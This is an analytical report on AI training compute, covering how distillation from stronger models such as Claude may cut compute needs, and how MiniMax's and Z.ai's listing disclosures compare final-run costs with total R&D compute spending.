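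Epoch AI estimates that the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute than is usual for their GPQA scores, and at least hundreds of times less for their MATH scores, so it is hard to give a general figure. Even the 7-billion-parameter model is within five points of R1 on MATH, but it is 22 points behind on GPQA, which demands more knowledge. Epoch AI describes these models as trained on R1's full probabilities for each token, whereas DeepSeek's report describes ordinary fine-tuning on written samples. Fine-tuning on samples makes the case more relevant to Claude, because according to Interconnects an outside customer doesn't receive the information needed to train on probabilities. DeepSeek could train on the probabilities of V4's specialist models because it owned them.

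According to Epoch AI, Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks after training on six times fewer tokens, which means six times less training compute under the 6ND rule. Epoch AI treats the six as an upper bound on what distillation contributed, since the developers improved other parts of the training too. The token count also leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which, according to Interconnects, included millions of GPU hours on the Frontier supercomputer as well as cloud credits. V3's entire final run took 2.8 million GPU hours, though on H800s, which differ from Frontier's chips, so the hours aren't directly comparable. An analyst who saw only Olmo 3's token count would overstate how much compute the project saved.

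Epoch AI makes what it calls a weak guess that distillation lets a developer come close to the best models' general abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It also notes that small models can't learn everything a large teacher can do, that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use, and that companies can withhold their strongest models. MiniMax spent a larger share of its R&D compute on final training runs than OpenAI did. Denain and Wu find this consistent with MiniMax learning from Claude, but they compared only three companies.

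The sceptics have a good argument about reinforcement learning. Interconnects points out that a model has to learn from its own attempts in that stage, and generating them takes most of the compute, so a developer can't replace them with another model's answers. Lambert thinks that distillation mainly helps at the start, when fine-tuning introduces a model to a new field, and that it matters less as developers scale up reinforcement learning. He also notes that open projects such as Olmo have struggled to switch to stronger teachers, and that a smaller one often works better. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly calls data from frontier models an efficient way to start on reasoning, and argues that losing it wouldn't slow Chinese developers much.

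These views are compatible with a severalfold saving in one stage of training, but none of this evidence measures the saving for MiniMax or Moonshot. Measuring it would require training the same model with and without Claude's outputs, which only the developers could do.

### What a FLOP estimate covers

The 6ND estimate still counts pre-training operations well when other models wrote some of the training text. K2's estimate of 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP is the same whoever wrote its 15.5 trillion tokens. If Moonshot ran the rewriting itself, that probably added a few percent, which is less than the uncertainty from attention and other omitted operations in some of the estimates above. Rewriting would add a lot only if a model wrote much of the corpus, reread long passages for each piece it wrote, or had most of its output discarded.

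The estimate is much weaker evidence of how much compute it takes to build such a model from scratch. If Claude's outputs cut a developer's training compute by a factor of three, a rival without a strong teacher model would need three times the compute in the published estimate to match the result. Efficiency comparisons have the same problem, because a company that learned from a better model will look better at training than it is.

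Analysts can't correct for this from the weights. Some models call themselves Claude, which Lambert attributes to fine-tuning on Claude's outputs. Denain and Wu mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 does this too, but put little weight on it because the web now contains a lot of text that Claude wrote. Epoch AI describes an analysis of the words that models overuse, which suggests DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to Google's, but is unsure how much to trust it. Such methods might identify which model wrote the training data, but they can't show how many tokens it generated.

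Casper and colleagues propose adding the teacher's compute to the student's total. If a teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train, this would raise K2's total more than thirtyfold. But a developer that trained its model on Claude's outputs couldn't report the combined total, because Anthropic hasn't published Claude's training compute.

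## MiniMax and Z.ai: what share of R&D compute the final run takes

An estimate of a model's training compute covers only the final run, but developers use a lot of compute before that run begins. When MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026, they disclosed how much they spend on R&D compute. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the companies' final training runs, which came to less than a quarter of the total at each company.

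### Work before the final run

Developers first test most design changes on small models. Each test may take only 1% or 2% of the final run's compute, but together the tests can take as much as the run itself. A change that helps a small model can still fail in a large one, so developers also run scaling tests, training progressively larger models to check that the gain persists. Runs at 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the final run's compute add up to only 11%, but a developer that does this for nine competing designs uses about as much compute as the final run.

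A failed run uses compute until the developer stops it. A finished model that the developer decides not to release takes as much compute to train as one it releases, and outsiders may never hear of it.

Chinese developers have described some of their small tests. DeepSeek tried FP8 on two versions of DeepSeek-V2 and trained a 30-billion-parameter model before R1. Moonshot compared ways of rewriting text on an early version of K2, and Meituan checked whether LongCat-2.0 would improve with more experts. None appears to have published the GPU hours of a failed or abandoned full-size run. DeepSeek has described training mistakes and rollbacks, but not the GPU hours they used. The compute used for all this work therefore has to be inferred from a company's total spending on R&D compute, which private companies rarely disclose.

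### The two listing documents

MiniMax counts the cloud cost of answering users' requests as cost of sales and the cloud cost of training as R&D. The training cost includes architecture experiments, large-scale evaluation and early prototypes as well as the training of its main models. MiniMax has no training clusters of its own, a strategy it calls "light-asset", according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*. Its cloud bills should therefore cover nearly all of its compute.

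| Period | Cloud spending on training | Share of MiniMax's R&D expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $4.1 million | 39% |
| 2023 | $47.2 million | 68% |
| 2024 | $140.6 million | 74% |
| First nine months of 2025 | $142.4 million | 79% |

In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $38.0 million on serving its models and nearly four times as much on training.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, reports in yuan. Denain and Wu converted its spending on R&D compute from July 2024 to June 2025 at 7.2 yuan to the dollar and got $216 million, about half of its R&D expenses for that period.

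Developers pay for a model's compute some months before they release it, so Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later. For Z.ai, those were the models released from October 2024 to September 2025. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models released in 2025. If a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, Denain and Wu counted the base model's compute only once.

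The one-quarter lag is an assumption, and an error in it would matter for companies growing this fast. Z.ai released GLM-4.6 in September 2025, almost three months after its spending window ended. If Z.ai did much of the training in July and August, the study includes that compute but not the money that paid for it.

### Converting FLOP to dollars

Most of the models' compute figures come from Epoch AI's database and are in FLOP. To compare them with spending, Denain and Wu used

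cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU hour,

where 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The peak speed is the H800's 989 trillion FLOP per second in BF16. They assumed a utilization of 15% to 35% for pre-training and fine-tuning, lower than Epoch AI's usual 30% to 50% because the H800 has slower memory and links than the H100. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU hour.

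At 25% utilization, one H800 does 8.9 × 10^17 useful FLOP in an hour. A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes 1.12 million GPU-hours and costs $2.2 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

| Assumption | Utilization | Price per hour | H800 hours | Cost of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the range | 25% | $2.00 | 1.12 million | $2.2 million |
| Cheapest pre-training | 35% | $1.50 | 0.80 million | $1.2 million |
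| Most expensive pre-training | 15% | $3.00 | 1.87 million | $5.6 million |
| Reinforcement learning, main text | 5% to 20% | $2.00 | 1.4 to 5.6 million | $2.8 to $11 million |
| Reinforcement learning, appendix | 1% to 10% | $2.00 | 2.8 to 28 million | $5.6 to $56 million |

DeepSeek-V3 provides a test of the formula, because DeepSeek reported its GPU hours. On the middle assumptions, V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would cost $7.4 million, compared with the $5.3 million that DeepSeek calculated for pre-training at the same hourly price. The formula's estimate is too high because V3, trained largely in FP8, reached 35% of the BF16 peak, more than the formula assumes. For models trained in FP8, Denain and Wu instead used a peak of 1,513 trillion FLOP per second, about 1.5 times the BF16 peak, although the H800's FP8 peak is twice its BF16 peak. Their figure would give $4.8 million for V3, about 9%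 too low. In their sample, this adjustment affects only MiniMax-M2.

The assumed prices also look reasonable for MiniMax. The $534,700 it reported for M1's reinforcement learning works out to $2.07 an hour.

Denain and Wu then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation 50,000 times with inputs drawn at random. They treated the ends of each input's range as the 10th and 90th percentiles. Under the distributions they describe, 10^24 FLOP of pre-training has a median cost of about $2.6 million, with a 90% interval of roughly $1.3 million to $5.2 million. In each draw, they applied one utilization rate and one price to all of a company's models. This makes sense if market conditions determine both, but it means that errors in them don't cancel out across models. The estimated total for a company is therefore uncertain by about a factor of two either way, even if every FLOP count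 is exact.

### The results

| | MiniMax | Z.ai | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 | 2024 |
| R&D compute, as given in the study | $141 million | $216 million | $5 billion |
| Share spent on final training runs | 22.6% | 12.3% | 9.6% |

The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate, in which about $500 million of OpenAI's spending went to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5 and the rest to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. Unlike the two Chinese companies, OpenAI had not published its spending in a listing document.

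Denain and Wu conclude that final runs take a minority of R&D compute spending, even at companies that differ greatly in size, country and business model. This seems right because no plausible correction for one of the Chinese companies brings its share above half. The exact percentages are much less certain. Epoch AI published the study in a newsletter for more opinionated or informal posts, which represent only their authors' views.

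### MiniMax's spending window and its video model

MiniMax spent about $180 million from October 2024 to September 2025, based on figures in its listing document. That total is $142.4 million for the first nine months of 2025 plus $37.5 million for the last quarter of 2024, calculated by subtracting an unaudited nine-month figure from the full-year figure. Denain and Wu give $141 million for the same period, but that matches the company's spending in calendar 2024.

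The 22.6% was probably calculated from $180 million rather than $141 million. Denain and Wu estimate that Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video model, cost $18 million to train and accounted for about 40% of the company's final-run compute. If final runs took 22.6% of $180 million, they cost $41 million, and Hailuo 02's share was 44%, close to that estimate. Using $141 million instead lowers the cost of final runs to $32 million and raises Hailuo 02's share to 56%. The $141 million is therefore more likely a mistake in the text than in the calculation. If the calculation did use $141 million, MiniMax's share should be about 17.7%.

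In either case, Hailuo 02's training compute is uncertain because MiniMax did not disclose enough to calculate it. Denain and Wu estimated that training cost between $5 million and $51 million. They considered the median of $18 million reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training the models that matter most to their business. But revenue is weak evidence of training cost. In the first nine months of 2025, the Talkie app and its Chinese version, Xingye, earned MiniMax slightly more than Hailuo did, yet that does not imply that the app needed its own $20 million training run.

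Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is $22 million for all the other final runs, out of $180 million in spending. Adding Hailuo 02 would raise the share to 15% if it cost $5 million and to 41% if it cost $51 million. Denain and Wu point out that 12.2% is too low for MiniMax's other models, because they removed Hailuo's final runs but couldn't remove the experiments that led to them.

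In theory, a developer behind the leaders should be able to copy what works, skip many experiments and put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this, but Z.ai is also behind the leaders, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Without the video model Hailuo, MiniMax's share is almost the same as Z.ai's, so the apparent support for the theory depends largely on one model whose cost is known only to within a factor of ten.

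Copying may save less than the theory suggests, according to Epoch AI, because even a company that knew exactly how a rival's new model worked would need perhaps three months for its own training run, plus time to find out which ideas work. Meanwhile, the leader would move further ahead. The high spending on experiments at both Chinese companies is consistent with this, but it doesn't show how much they would have spent without rivals to learn from.

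### Z.ai's own machines and the cost of reinforcement learning

Z.ai's $216 million includes only the fees it paid other companies for computing. Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment, but the listing document doesn't separately report the cost of the hardware used for R&D. Omitting that cost understates R&D compute and overstates the final run's share.

Including the hardware Z.ai owns would probably lower the final run's share of R&D compute only modestly. Denain and Wu infer from Z.ai's disclosures that most of its R&D ran on rented machines. Z.ai's 2024 depreciation on all its property and equipment, including assets unrelated to R&D, was 270 million yuan (about $38 million). Counting all of that as R&D compute would lower the share from 12.3% to 10.5%. Leases and electricity could lower it a little more.

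Denain and Wu give two utilization ranges for reinforcement learning, and the choice between them could matter more. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 10% for the range in the main text and about 3% for the one in the appendix, where they describe the simulation, so the same reinforcement learning costs about three times as much under the appendix's range. If reinforcement learning made up a tenth of Z.ai's final-run cost under the main text's range, switching to the appendix's would raise that cost by about a fifth and the final run's share of R&D compute from 12.3% to 15%. R1-Zero's utilization of roughly 2% fits the appendix better. The choice makes little difference for models from 2024 and early 2025, because companies did little reinforcement learning then, but it would matter a lot for a similar study of 2026 models.

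### Dollars and operations

These shares measure spending. The final run's share of FLOP is probably higher, because GPUs are used less fully during research. Researchers leave gaps between experiments, jobs crash, and debugging occupies machines without doing much arithmetic. Engineers put much more effort into keeping chips busy during a large final run.

Suppose final runs reached 25% utilization and all other R&D reached 10%, at the same price per hour. The shares would change as follows.

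| Company | Share of spending | Share of FLOP on these assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 42% |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 21% |

Nobody has published GPU utilization for research work at these companies, so the last column is only an illustration. Some research may use GPUs better than a final run does, because a small experiment on one machine needs no slow links between machines. Still, reading "12.3% of R&D compute" as 12.3% of all operations could be wrong by a factor of two.

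### Reports since the listings

Both companies have since published results for the first half of 2026. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports R&D expenses of $296.9 million, up from $124.3 million a year earlier, and attributes the increase mainly to cloud services for training. MiniMax's employees cost $68.9 million in total in that period. Even if all of them worked in R&D, about $228 million would remain for other R&D costs, nearly all of it compute if the mix was similar to 2025. MiniMax therefore probably spent more on R&D compute in those six months than in the twelve months that Denain and Wu studied.

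Taibo, a news site, reported that MiniMax's R&D expenses were $253 million in 2025. If 79% of that was compute, as in the first nine months, MiniMax spent about $200 million on compute that year.

Z.ai's R&D expenses grew more slowly, rising 34% from 1.59 billion yuan to 2.13 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). These expenses include salaries, so they can't replace the study's compute figure.

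Estimating a share for 2026 would also require the training compute of the companies' new models. MiniMax released the weights of H3, a video model, shortly after the half-year ended. Analysts can count its parameters, which they couldn't do for Hailuo 02, but they can't tell from the weights how much video MiniMax trained it on. Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) describes Z.ai's plan for a second listing, in Shanghai, mainly to pay for model development, and reports that MiniMax is exploring one too. A new prospectus could update the figures for spending on R&D compute, but companies don't normally tell investors how much of it went to each model.

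### Dividing a final run by the share

An analyst who knows the cost of a developer's final run might divide it by one of these shares to estimate the developer's total spending on R&D compute. This method can be tested on the three companies, since their total spending is known or at least estimated. The table divides each company's final-run spending by each share in turn, using the corrected $180 million for MiniMax.

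| Company | Final runs | Divided by MiniMax's share | Divided by Z.ai's share | Divided by OpenAI's share | Reported or estimated R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | $41 million | $180 million | $331 million | $424 million | $180 million |
| Z.ai | $27 million | $118 million | $216 million | $277 million | $216 million |
| OpenAI | $480 million | $2.1 billion | $3.9 billion | $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion |

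Using each company's own share gives the right answer by construction. Using another company's share gives 0.4 to 2.4 times the right answer, which is good enough for an order-of-magnitude estimate. But this test is easier than an analyst's normal task, which starts from one model and not from all of a company's final runs in a year.

For DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million final run, the method gives an R&D cost of $25 million, $45 million or $58 million. All three are above the $6.7 million to $22 million implied by the ratios from older models, and they give some idea of how much earlier research DeepSeek's figure could leave out. Each is at best V3's proportional part of the company's R&D. To estimate DeepSeek's annual spending, one would have to add the final runs of the other models it released around the same time before dividing by the final run's share of R&D.

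Even that part isn't well defined. V3 uses V2's attention design, and later DeepSeek models reused much of what the company developed for V3, so any division of research compute among them is arbitrary. The ratio also changes with the size of the final run. A developer that trains the same design on twice as many tokens doubles the compute used in the final run without needing twice as many experiments, so dividing the final run's compute by a fixed share would wrongly double the estimate of its research compute.

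Applying the shares to FLOP adds the problem that research and final runs may use chips at different utilization rates. Dividing V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by Z.ai's 12.3% gives 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP for all R&D. If research used chips at 10% utilization and final runs at 25%, the total would be 1.3 × 10^25, about half as much. A better use of the shares is to give a range in dollars, without converting it to FLOP, and state which company each end comes from.

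### What new ideas cost to find

Published research provides separate evidence of how much compute experiments need. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it adds up the compute of every model trained for the original paper, including ablations.

Most of the totals he lists as examples are tiny compared with a final run's. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one eight-GPU machine, about 0.001% of V3's pre-training compute. FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention, took 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Nine of the 36 needed almost no compute because they were more efficient ways to do the same mathematics, though testing some of them required many GPUs at once. About half of the 36 would have been possible with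 no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with hardware no faster than eight H100s.

These figures seem hard to reconcile with the listing documents. After subtracting final runs, MiniMax had about $139 million left for other R&D, enough for 70 million GPU hours at $2 each. At 10% utilization, those hours would provide 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, around 40,000 times the compute used in the FlashAttention experiments.

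Much of the gap comes from compute that Barnett did not count. Papers rarely include the ideas that failed, so he describes his totals as lower bounds on the compute used. He also counted only the work that introduced each improvement, and left out later tests of whether it still works in a large model. A company building large models probably uses the most compute on those tests. MiniMax's budget also paid for post-training research and for video and speech models, which Barnett left out.

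Barnett's list also shows that a developer can take many of its improvements from others. Only 5 of the 17 he catalogued for V3 came from DeepSeek, and he suspects that even this overstates its contribution, because companies tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek still had to check that the other 12 worked together in its own model, but it did not have to repeat the failed attempts that preceded them.

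However, Barnett found that the compute used to develop new improvements grew about 2.5-fold a year among those that needed a significant amount. If that continues, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, which would cost $2.2 million under the middle assumptions above, or more if the experiments used their chips less efficiently.
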